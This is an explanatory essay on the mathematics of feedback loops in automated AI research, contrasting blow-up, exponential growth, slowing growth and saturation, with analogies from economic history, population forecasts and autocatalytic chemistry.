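# Which feedback structures make automated AI research explode and which make it level off

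## The feedback loop in AI research and the shapes its growth can take

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems for part of the research that produces better systems. Models write code, run experiments and suggest changes to training methods, and their successors then do the same work better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

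Researchers disagree about where such a loop leads. Progress might keep accelerating and, in some models, reach infinity at a finite date. It might also grow exponentially at a steady rate, slow down, or level off at a ceiling. The fact that AI improves AI is compatible with all of these outcomes.

### Good's argument and what it leaves open

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the step that repeats. He reasons that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines. It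 can therefore build a machine more intelligent than any that people can build, and since people built it, the new machine will be more intelligent than it is. The new machine can do the same, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

However, intelligence can keep rising without exploding. Suppose that one machine gains a unit of intelligence over its designer, the next gains half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its predecessor, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain never exceeds two units. Or suppose that each machine gains a full unit but takes twice as long to design as the one before. Intelligence then rises for ever, but more and more slowly. Good's premises imply that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. Cunningham, Althoff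 and colleagues (2026) make the objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop.

An early attempt to supply the missing quantities came from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when the human computer science community does the work, and that the pace rises in proportion when AI researchers join in. Let R be the size of the combined community, with the human community equal to 1. Let m be yearly spending on AI researchers, measured by how many human communities it would buy at the starting price. His equations then reduce to

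dR/dt = a(R² − 1)/2 + m, with a = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.17.

Once R is large, the squared term dominates, so a community twice the size grows about four times as fast. R reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive m: after about four and a half years if m is 1, about 11 if it is 0.1, and only about 21 if it is 0.01. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he concluded only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

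### How the loop runs

Solomonoff's loop relied on cheaper hardware, but much recent work starts from software, since a better algorithm needs no new chip factory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop driven by software alone from one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology and one that needs AI-driven advances in chip production as well. The software loop is the simplest to describe because the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

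The software level, written S, measures how much AI work or capability a given amount of compute yields. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the compute, S doubles. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the basic text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A turn of the loop begins when a developer uses training compute to train a new model. The model's capability depends on the software level, S, and the amount of training compute. The developer then runs many copies of the model on inference compute, the hardware that serves finished models. These copies supply AI labour by reading results, writing code and proposing changes. Most proposals need testing, so human staff and AI systems carry out trial runs on experimental compute, which is used for models that the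 public never uses. Changes that pass the tests raise S. With the same amount of training compute, the next training run then produces a more capable model, which does more research work on the same inference hardware.

A shortage of any one kind of compute can slow the loop. Too little training compute limits what the next model can do, too little inference compute limits how many AI researchers can work at once, and too little experimental compute leaves their ideas untested. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 R&D compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

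Many models of the loop count only the growing quantity of AI labour and ignore its quality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, remarks that these models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, but not of intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers would presumably also work on making their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

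Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more AI labour speeds up software improvement by 0.6%, the elasticity is 0.6. Elasticities multiply along a chain and add up across separate routes, so the whole loop can be reduced to one number. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, S affects its own rate of improvement directly, because past discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder, and indirectly, through AI capabilities. In a made-up example, the direct elasticity is 0.3, a 1% rise in S adds 1% to AI labour, and the labour elasticity is 0.6. The total is then 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the labour elasticity were 0.8, the total would be 1.1.

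This total is the feedback order, p, and the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters a great deal.

### The growth equation and its solutions

If p stays the same as the level rises, the loop obeys

dx/dt = k·x^p,

where x is the level of whatever grows (here S) and k collects everything that stays fixed, such as the human staff and the stock of chips. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^(p−1). With p above 1 this rate rises as x rises. With p equal to 1 it stays constant, and with p below 1 it falls.

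To solve the equation, move the powers of x to one side and integrate from the starting level x₀. Writing g = k·x₀^(p−1) for the initial growth rate, the result for any p other than 1 is

x(t) = x₀·[1 + (1 − p)·g·t]^(1/(1−p)),

and for p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, x(t) = x₀·e^(gt).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows at a constant rate and x grows as a power of time. x grows linearly when p is 0, quadratically when p is ½, and as the tenth power of time when p is 0.9. Its proportional growth rate, g/(1 + (1 − p)·g·t), falls towards zero but never reaches it.

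When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and its exponent is negative. The bracket reaches zero, and x infinity, at

T = 1/(g(p − 1)).

This is called blow-up, and the growth that leads to it is hyperbolic. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that blow-up comes no later than T if growth is at least as fast as k·x^p with p above 1, even when the equation does not hold exactly. It also shows that blow-up cannot happen if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

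None of these solutions levels off. People often speak of diminishing returns as though they must bring progress to a halt, but growth with p below 1 passes every level eventually, however slow it becomes. Ord points out that standard growth models have this property only because they use a simple power law, and that a more flexible equation can easily produce a plateau. Epidemiologists have both versions in use. The forecasting paper *Is it growing exponentially fast?* applies the power-law equation, with p between 0 and 1, to the cumulative number of cases early in an outbreak. For an epidemic that burns out, *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* multiplies the right-hand side by a braking factor:

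dx/dt = k·x^p·(1 − x/K).

Here K is the final size of the epidemic. The factor is close to 1 at the start and falls to zero as x approaches K, so growth stops there. With p = 1 this is the logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. In software, K would be the best efficiency that any algorithm could reach on the given hardware.

The four possible outcomes are thus blow-up, steady exponential growth, growth that slows without a ceiling, and saturation at a ceiling. The ceiling is separate from p, so a system could start with p above 1, accelerate for a long time and still saturate.

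### Software that triples every year

By a common estimate, AI software triples in efficiency each year, so g = ln 3, or about 1.1. The blow-up date is then 1/(1.1 × 0.2), or about 4.5 years away, if p = 1.2, and about 18 years away if p = 1.05. The table shows the software level over time, starting from 1. The saturating case has p = 1, the same k and a ceiling of 100.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 with ceiling | p = 1 | p = 1.05 | p = 1.2 |
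|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9 | 10.3 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 21 | 27 | 37 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 45 | 81 | 143 | about 38,000 |
| 10 | 334 | 99.8 | 59,049 | about 8.4 million | past blow-up |

Measurements of software progress are so rough that a year of data would hardly separate these columns. Even after four years, the ranking can be misleading. At that point the saturating curve is twice as high as the p = 0.8 curve, but by year ten it has leveled off at less than a third of that curve's level. The columns for 1 and 1.05 stay close for two years, although only one of them ends in blow-up.

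The blow-up date is also sensitive to g. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold. At sixfold, g is about 1.8, and the blow-up for p = 1.2 comes after 2.8 years instead of 4.5.

We can infer little about p from past exponential growth, because k was not fixed. Software tripled each year, while research staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled, according to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. If those inputs stopped growing, software would at first keep growing at the same rate, then follow the column for its value of p.

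Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth far before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. Ord thinks a hyperbolic model can still be useful, just as an exponential model is useful for the early part of growth that later slows. The hyperbola may hold for only a short time but over a huge range of levels. In the p = 1.2 column, for example, software passes a thousand times its starting level after 3.4 years and a million times after 4.3.

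### Loops, automation, acceleration and infinity

Cunningham and colleagues give definitions that distinguish four claims about AI research: that a feedback loop exists, that research is fully automated, that growth accelerates, and that growth becomes infinite. People often infer each claim from the one before it.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Arguably, most technologies have such a loop, and AI has had one for a long time. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example, but this doesn't mean that progress in computing must be explosive.

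Research is automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Full automation means that AI does all of the research, which may happen later because of regulation or slow adoption. Neither condition determines p, so a laboratory staffed entirely by AI would still follow the p = 0.8 column if ideas became harder to find quickly enough.

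Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises with the level reached while outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed. In the power-law equation, this means p is above 1. This does not require full automation, because a constant human staff can still do part of the work, but tasks that only people can do may lower p as AI labour increases.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration always ends this way if p stays constant above 1, but not necessarily if p changes. For example, if p is 1.2 until software has improved a hundredfold and 0.8 from then on, growth accelerates a lot without an explosion. The growth rate climbs from 1.1 to about 2.8 a year over the first 2.7 years, then declines, returning to 1.1 when software has improved ten-thousandfold.

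Other authors use the same words more loosely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's chain of ever better machines, whether or not anything diverges. GovAI uses "intelligence explosion" for the compression of years of progress into months or less, which describes the speed of progress but not the shape of the curve. Ord points out that AI could make a decade of human-only progress every year without changing the shape at all, and that this alone would bring many of the dangers. In the equation, such a speed-up is a tenfold jump in k. With p held at 0.8, the table's ten-year gain of 334 would take one year, and the growth rate would fall throughout.

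## Mathematical conditions for blow-up, threshold behaviour and saturation

Real feedback does not have to follow a power law. It may strengthen or weaken as the level x rises, and losses may offset some of the gains. The more general equation dx/dt = f(x), in which the speed of growth depends only on x, covers these cases as well as growth under a ceiling.

### Osgood's criterion

At level x, growing by a small amount dx takes a time dx/f(x). The time from the starting level x₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

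T = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, x blows up at time T. Otherwise, x remains finite at all times, however fast it grows. This result is called Osgood's test. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states it for any f that is positive from x₀ upwards and nowhere infinitely steep. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) extends it to equations with random noise.

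The table applies the test to four feedback rules, each starting from x = 2.

| f(x) | Proportional growth rate | Time to a million | Time to 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 13.1 | 229.6 | never |
| x·ln x | ln x | 3.0 | 5.8 | never |
| x·(ln x)² | (ln x)² | 1.370 | 1.438 | 1.443 |
| x² | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For x², the integral from x₀ to infinity is 1/x₀, which is finite. For x·ln x, the integral up to level x is ln(ln x) − ln(ln x₀), which grows extremely slowly but without limit. If the logarithm is squared, giving x·(ln x)², the integral to infinity is finite again, at 1/ln x₀.

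A rising growth rate does not by itself imply blow-up. Under the x·ln x rule, the solution is x₀ raised to the power e^t, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially for ever, yet x is finite at every date. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I growth explosion", in which the growth rate rises without bound over time. A "Type II" explosion produces infinite output in finite time. Growth can also accelerate without either kind of explosion. With f(x) = x²/(1 + x), the growth rate climbs towards 1 but stays below it, so growth ends up exponential.

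Whether a growth model has a singularity can depend on the modeller's choice of formula. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes two models of the long acceleration in human history. Ronald Lee's 1988 model makes the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both, so growth can speed up for ever without a singularity. In 1993 Michael Kremer adapted Lee's model to use a standard economic production function, which gives a power law and produces a singularity.

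The same problem affects attempts to measure the feedback order. At any level, p is the percentage by which f rises when x rises by 1%. For x·ln x, p is 1 + 1/ln x, or about 1.07 when x is a million. For x·(ln x)², it is 1 + 2/ln x, or about 1.14. Both values stay above 1 and fall towards it as x grows, but only the second rule leads to blow-up. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from logged data on AI capabilities and resources. An estimate above 1 would be good evidence of acceleration at the current level, but inferring a singularity would also require knowing how p behaves at levels nobody has reached.

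### Doubling times

Doubling times give the same result without calculus. If p is constant and above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, all of them together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years.

For the software that triples every year, with p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.1 months and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 7.1/(1 − 0.87), or about 55 months, which is the four and a half years found earlier.

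Growth blows up in finite time only if the doubling times have a finite sum, and shrinking doubling times don't guarantee that. If x grows at rate x·ln x, starting from 2, the nth doubling takes ln((n + 1)/n), which is roughly 1/n. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum, so x does not blow up in finite time. If x grows at rate x·(ln x)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n² and their sum is finite, so x does blow up. Under x·ln x, the tenth doubling takes about 90% as long as the ninth, which would be hard to tell from a constant ratio of 87%, which would lead to blow-up.

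For software, the difference might not matter much in practice. A millionfold improvement is only 20 doublings. If no more are available, the behaviour of the infinite series is irrelevant, and what matters is how long those 20 doublings take.

### Thresholds from losses

So far x could only rise. Now subtract a loss in proportion to the level, such as deaths in a population or wear in machinery:

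dx/dt = x² − x.

At x = 1 the gain and the loss cancel. Below 1 the loss is larger, so x decays towards zero, and above 1 the gain is larger and x blows up. Osgood's integral gives the blow-up time from a starting value x₀ as ln(x₀/(x₀ − 1)), which is 0.7 for x₀ = 2, 2.4 for x₀ = 1.1 and 4.6 for x₀ = 1.01. In the time x takes to reach infinity from 1.01, it would fall from 0.99 to about 0.5.

With a general gain s·x^p and a loss d·x, the threshold for p above 1 is

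x* = (d/s)^(1/(p−1)).

The threshold can be very high when feedback is weak. If d is 1.5 times s, the threshold is 1.5 for p = 2, about 7.6 for p = 1.2 and about 3,300 for p = 1.05. When p is below 1, gains instead exceed losses at low x and fall short of them at high x, so x settles at (s/d)^(1/(1−p)) from any positive start. The loss therefore makes growth level off rather than just slow down, even without a fixed limit on what is possible.

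Roodman shows that a small difference in starting conditions can determine whether a simulated economy explodes. The economy has four inputs: population, technology, capital and human capital (people's skills and education). Population starts at 1 and the other three at a common lower value. If that value is 0.03107, the economy stays in a poverty trap, but at 0.03117 it escapes and explodes around the year 1800.

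Random shocks blur the threshold, so either outcome can follow from any starting point. When Roodman fitted a version of the model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 1 million BCE, it gave a 97.8% chance that an economy starting there would never take off. He suggests that either humanity was lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, which he thinks it surely is. The same fit gives a loss rate of only about 0.004% a year, which he notes is implausibly low for machines or skills but can make sense if ideas are what accumulates in the long run. Algorithms are ideas too, so such losses presumably matter less for software than for chemical systems, where molecules break down or wash away.

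### Hyperbolic growth below a ceiling

A ceiling, by contrast, hardly matters at first and becomes decisive later. In the earlier equation with the braking factor, now with p above 1, the proportional growth rate is k·x^(p−1)·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. This rate rises at first, as in hyperbolic growth, and peaks when x reaches K·(p − 1)/p, which is half the ceiling for p = 2, a sixth of it for p = 1.2 and one twenty-first for p = 1.05. After that the proportional growth rate falls, although x may still increase by more each month than it did the month before.

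Here is the tripling software again, with p = 1.2 and three different assumptions about the ceiling.

| Years | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 172 | 217 | 217 |
| 4 | about 900 | about 37,000 | about 38,000 |
| 5 | 999 | about 1 million | past blow-up |

After two years, the lowest ceiling changes the level by 2%. A slightly smaller feedback order would change it more, since with p = 1.19 and no ceiling the level would be 17.2. Measurements of software progress are so rough that nobody could tell from two years of data whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was a ceiling at all.

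Better statistics would help only a little. The ceiling K reduces the growth rate by the fraction x/K, so at a hundredth of the ceiling the growth rate is 1% below that of the pure hyperbola. Data contain little information about K until x is a fair fraction of it, and by then most of the doublings are over. With a ceiling of a million, the growth rate peaks when x is about 167,000, after 17 of the 20 doublings.

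Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million postpones this peak by only about 14 months, from just under three years to just over four, and cuts the shortest doubling time from about 99 days to 25. An S-shaped curve can therefore include a period of very rapid change, and we can infer little about how extreme that period will be from knowing that growth must level off somewhere. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when frictions will slow the AI research loop.

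### The population doomsday formula

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. The three argued that humans can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might grow faster. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts, they used 24 estimates of world population, from the start of the Christian era to 1958. Their best fit was

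N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This corresponds to a feedback order of about 2, so each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The typical error was about 7%, over nearly two thousand years. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the authors gave a margin of 5.5 years either way. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of his research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the forecast was tongue in cheek.

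The population kept pace with the formula for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for that year, when there were just over 6 billion, and nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were just under 8 billion. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the doomsday date passed.

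The growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. A hyperbola with p close to 2 requires a growth rate of roughly one divided by the number of years left before the blow-up, or 1.7% a year in 1968 and 2.5% in 1987. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half. Population was still above the forecast in 1987 only because it had earlier grown faster than the formula required. Anyone checking a hyperbolic forecast should therefore look at the growth rate as well as the level, since the level can keep up with the forecast for two decades after the acceleration has stopped.

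The direct cause of the slowdown in population growth was a fall in worldwide fertility, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Growing wealth and technology no longer led to faster population growth, a change in the feedback that no fit to earlier data could have revealed. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the slowdown to finite resources, which the formula omits. That would be a ceiling of the K type, but it is not the obvious explanation, because living standards in most of the world were rising as growth slowed.

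### Roodman's model and the meaning of a pole

A pole is a date at which a formula goes to infinity. Since no real population can be infinite, the model must fail by that date, and it may fail long before, as it did for population. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

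Roodman's own model concerns gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. He makes the growth rate depend on a power of output, plus a constant loss or gain and random shocks. His preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and has a feedback order of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date of the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

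*Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives a simple example of how such strong feedback could arise. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises every input to 2. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input to 6 and output to 36.

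In continuous time, the inputs in this example follow dx/dt = x², so their feedback order is 2. Output is the square of the input level, which gives it a feedback order of 1.5, close to Roodman's estimate. The value of p thus depends on which quantity is measured, but both blow up at the same date. Roodman finds that explosion can occur even if ideas are getting harder to find, because a bigger economy can spend more on searching for them. In models of this kind, steady growth generally requires some input to grow at a rate fixed outside the model.

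The fit behind the 2047 date supports the view that growth has accelerated over a very long period, but it is a poor guide to the next few decades. With a feedback order of 1.55 and 28 years to go, the economy should have been growing at roughly 6.5% a year in 2019, but output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date was also earlier, at 2031, so adding 19 years of data moved it 16 years later. An alternative series of historical estimates gave 2022. Roodman also found that growth was surprisingly fast by the model's standards in the nineteenth century and has been slower than predicted since 1990. He leaves open whether this slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

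Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He points out that innovations take time to spread, that energy and natural resources are limited, and that people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added a slowly replenishing stock of natural resources that production depletes, the simulated economy still accelerated for centuries, but its take-off exhausted the resources and output collapsed before reaching infinity. He concludes that an impossible prediction from a simple model is no reason to dismiss accelerating growth altogether. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another large but finite economic explosion, most plausibly caused by AI.

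## What autocatalytic chemistry shows about runaway growth

A fit to historical data gives a value for the feedback order, p, but doesn't show what determines it. In chemistry, the reactions determine the order, and experimenters can sometimes change it.

A reaction is autocatalytic if its product speeds up its own formation. The idea also applies to networks of reactions. Gagrani, Blanco and colleagues (2023), in *Polyhedral geometry and combinatorics of an autocatalytic ecosystem*, call a network autocatalytic if it can produce each substance in some core group faster than it uses that substance up. The network takes in other substances as food and gives off waste. The paper also cites a finding that some networks speed up without being autocatalytic, so acceleration alone does not prove autocatalysis.

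### Molecules that copy themselves

The simplest replicator, A, turns a food molecule, E, into another A:

A + E → 2A.

Chemists usually assume mass-action kinetics, in which the rate of a reaction is proportional to the concentration of each ingredient. While food is plentiful, its concentration hardly changes, so the rate is proportional to the amount of A. The feedback order is 1, and growth is exponential.

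The first synthetic replicator grew more slowly than this. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made a six-base piece of DNA that acts as a template for its own formation. Two three-base pieces line up along the template and join to form a second template. The two templates tend to stay bound together, and a bound template cannot line up new pieces. This produced growth of order ½, as von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) recount in *The monetary growth order*, which applies the mathematics of replicators to bank interest. Chemists call such growth parabolic because the amount rises as the square of time.

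The square root comes from the pairing. Let f be the concentration of free templates. Two free templates have to meet to form a pair, so at equilibrium the concentration of pairs is proportional to f². If nearly all templates are in pairs, the total, x, is also roughly proportional to f², so f is roughly proportional to √x. Only free templates make copies, so dx/dt is roughly proportional to √x.

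At low concentrations few templates pair up, and the order p is close to 1. It falls to ⅔ when half of the templates are in pairs and to about 0.53 when nine-tenths are. The order therefore drops as the replicator accumulates, even with plenty of food left. Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, explains that the number of descendants per parent falls from one generation to the next when p is below 1, stays the same when p equals 1, and rises when p is above 1.

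Stirring can raise the reaction order of self-replication. *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism* (Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues, 2015) describes a replicator made of six peptide units joined in a ring. The rings stack into fibres that grow only at their ends, so most of the replicator sits inactive in the middle. Stirring breaks the fibres and creates new ends. The average fibre was 745 nanometres long at 200 revolutions a minute and 97 nanometres at 1,500, and the replicator came to dominate the mixture sooner at the higher speed.

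To measure the order, the team added four different amounts of replicator to samples of the same food mixture and compared the initial growth rates. The initial rate was proportional to the amount added to the power 0.996 (standard deviation 0.166). The measurement alone could not rule out an order slightly below 1, so the team also simulated the mechanism, which gave 1.000. When they switched off breakage in the simulation, the order fell to about 0.5. The rings copied themselves in both simulations, but the number of active ends kept pace with the total only with breakage on.

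### A closed cycle with only exponential growth

Feedback can also pass through several substances. In one of the simplest examples, A turns into B, and B splits into two molecules of A:

A → B, B → 2A.

If both reactions have a rate constant of 1, the amounts a and b obey

da/dt = −a + 2b, db/dt = a − b.

Suppose both amounts grow at the same proportional rate, g. The equations then become (g + 1)a = 2b and (g + 1)b = a. Combining them gives (g + 1)² = 2, so g = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Any starting mixture settles at 59% A and 41% B and then doubles every 1.7 time units.

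Gagrani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Topological bounds on the dynamical growth rate of chemical reaction networks*, derive the same rate from the structure of the network. They calculate the largest ratio of production to consumption that a network can achieve for all its substances at once. In the example, this ratio is √2, because one lap of the cycle doubles the number of molecules but takes two steps. They prove that the steady growth rate is at most this ratio minus 1, multiplied by a factor that depends on the speed of the reactions. That factor is 1 in the example, and the network grows at exactly this limit.

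Faster reactions raise the growth rate, but growth stays exponential. If A turns into B ten times as fast, the growth rate only doubles, to 0.84. Even if that step is instantaneous, the growth rate is only 1, because B still takes time to split. Each reaction has a single ingredient, so when a and b both double, every reaction rate doubles too, and the proportional growth rate stays the same. For the same reason, a cycle with a hundred such steps would also grow exponentially.

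### Hypercycles and the hyperchain theorem

An order above 1 requires an additional mechanism, such as a substance that speeds up the copying of another replicator. Manfred Eigen proposed a scheme of this kind, the hypercycle, in 1971 and later developed it with Peter Schuster. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) describes it as a cycle of connected, self-replicating molecules. Each molecule catalyses the copying of the next. Eigen and Schuster wanted to explain how early life could have preserved genetic information, even though long molecules need enzymes to correct copying errors and only a long molecule can carry the instructions for making those enzymes.

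Craciun, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Autocatalytic systems and recombination*, give the equations for a ring of three:

dx₁/dt = x₁x₃, dx₂/dt = x₁x₂, dx₃/dt = x₂x₃.

If the three amounts start equal, they stay equal, and each obeys dx/dt = x², so the feedback order is 2. If they all start at 1, they reach infinity after one time unit.

Joshi and Craciun (2020), in *Autocatalytic Networks*, extend the hypercycle to any pattern of catalysis and call the result a hyperchain. Every reaction in a hyperchain has the form

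Xᵢ + Xⱼ → 2Xᵢ + Xⱼ.

The molecule Xⱼ catalyses the copying of Xᵢ. In a diagram of the network, each reaction is an arrow from Xⱼ to Xᵢ. Joshi and Craciun prove that a hyperchain with mass-action kinetics avoids blow-up if and only if the arrows form no closed loop, including an arrow from a substance to itself. The result holds for any positive rate constants.

The proof that a loop causes blow-up assumes that the ring of three never blows up and derives a contradiction. Each substance grows at a rate equal to the amount of its catalyst, and Joshi and Craciun show that, under this assumption, it must exceed its catalyst at all times except for a limited total period. At some moment, then, x₂ would be larger than x₁, x₃ larger than x₂, and x₁ larger than x₃, which is impossible.

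Growth can still be extremely fast without a loop. If we remove the arrow from X₃ to X₁ and again start all three amounts at 1, nothing copies X₁, so it stays at 1. X₂ grows exponentially, and X₃ grows at a rate that rises exponentially. After five time units X₃ is about 10⁶⁴, but it never blows up, much as under the x·ln x rule.

Restoring the missing arrow at a millionth of the strength of the others brings back the blow-up, after about three time units instead of one. But X₃ grows roughly ten-millionfold before X₁ doubles. If the food ran out before then, the weak arrow would make no noticeable difference, even though in theory it determines whether growth is finite or infinite.

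A loop affects the two networks differently because their arrows represent different reactions. In the A–B cycle, an arrow means that one molecule turns into the other, at a rate proportional to the amount of the first. In a hypercycle, an arrow means that one molecule catalyzes the copying of another without being used up, at a rate proportional to the product of their amounts. Doubling every amount therefore doubles the rates in the A–B cycle but quadruples them in the hypercycle.

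### The same reactions in a growing cell

The hyperchain theorem assumes a fixed volume, but a living cell's volume grows along with its contents. Molecules react when they meet, so reaction rates depend on concentrations. Lin, Kussell and colleagues (2020), in *Origin of exponential growth in nonlinear reaction networks*, use these two facts to explain why cells often grow exponentially even though their reactions are highly nonlinear.

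A network is scalable if multiplying all the amounts by any number c also multiplies every reaction rate by c. The definition also requires that the rates vary smoothly and that a reaction stop when an ingredient runs out. The growth rate of a scalable network depends only on each substance's share of the total, not on the total itself. Since the shares always add up to 1, the growth rate cannot rise without limit, so blow-up is impossible.

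The hypercycle's order of growth depends on how the volume changes. If the volume grows in proportion to the total amount, N, the first equation becomes dx₁/dt = x₁x₃/N, in suitable units, and the other two change in the same way. When all three amounts equal x, N = 3x, so dx/dt = x²/(3x) = x/3. The reactions are the same, but the order drops from 2 to 1 because each catalyst is spread through a larger volume as its amount increases.

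Scalable networks need not grow smoothly. Lin and colleagues simulated networks whose composition oscillates or varies chaotically, and the average growth rate still settled at a constant. They also prove that a scalable network can keep growing exponentially only if it contains an autocatalytic circuit, a set of reactions that makes everything those reactions depend on. Their model assumes an unlimited supply of materials, so shortages play no part in the result.

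### Hydrogen and oxygen

Real explosions do not require a hypercycle, or even an order above 1. Nikolay Semyonov and Cyril Hinshelwood shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on how reactions proceed, which included the branching chains that make hydrogen and oxygen explode. The chains run through highly reactive fragments called radicals:

- H + O₂ → OH + O
- O + H₂ → OH + H
- OH + H₂ → H₂O + H

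The third reaction happens twice for each run of the other two, since they produce two OH radicals between them. In total, one hydrogen atom goes in and three come out. Radicals also disappear, for example when they stick to the wall of the vessel. If each radical adds f new ones per second through branching, and a fraction g vanishes per second, the number of radicals, n, obeys

dn/dt = (f − g)·n.

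When f is 1,000 and g is 990, the number of radicals grows nearly 500-million-fold in two seconds, but raising g to 1,010 makes it shrink by the same factor in that time.

Raising the pressure can either start or stop explosions. At around 500 °C and very low pressure, the mixture does not explode because radicals reach the walls before they can branch. At somewhat higher pressure, branching outpaces the loss of radicals at the walls, and the mixture explodes. At higher pressure still, the explosions stop because three-way collisions, which turn H and O₂ into the less reactive HO₂, increase faster than branching does. If the pressure rises further, the mixture explodes again.

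The order in this equation is 1 on both sides of the threshold between exponential growth and decay. If termination is faster than branching, the reaction cannot explode, however many radicals it starts with. When the order p is above 1, a high enough starting level can overcome the losses.

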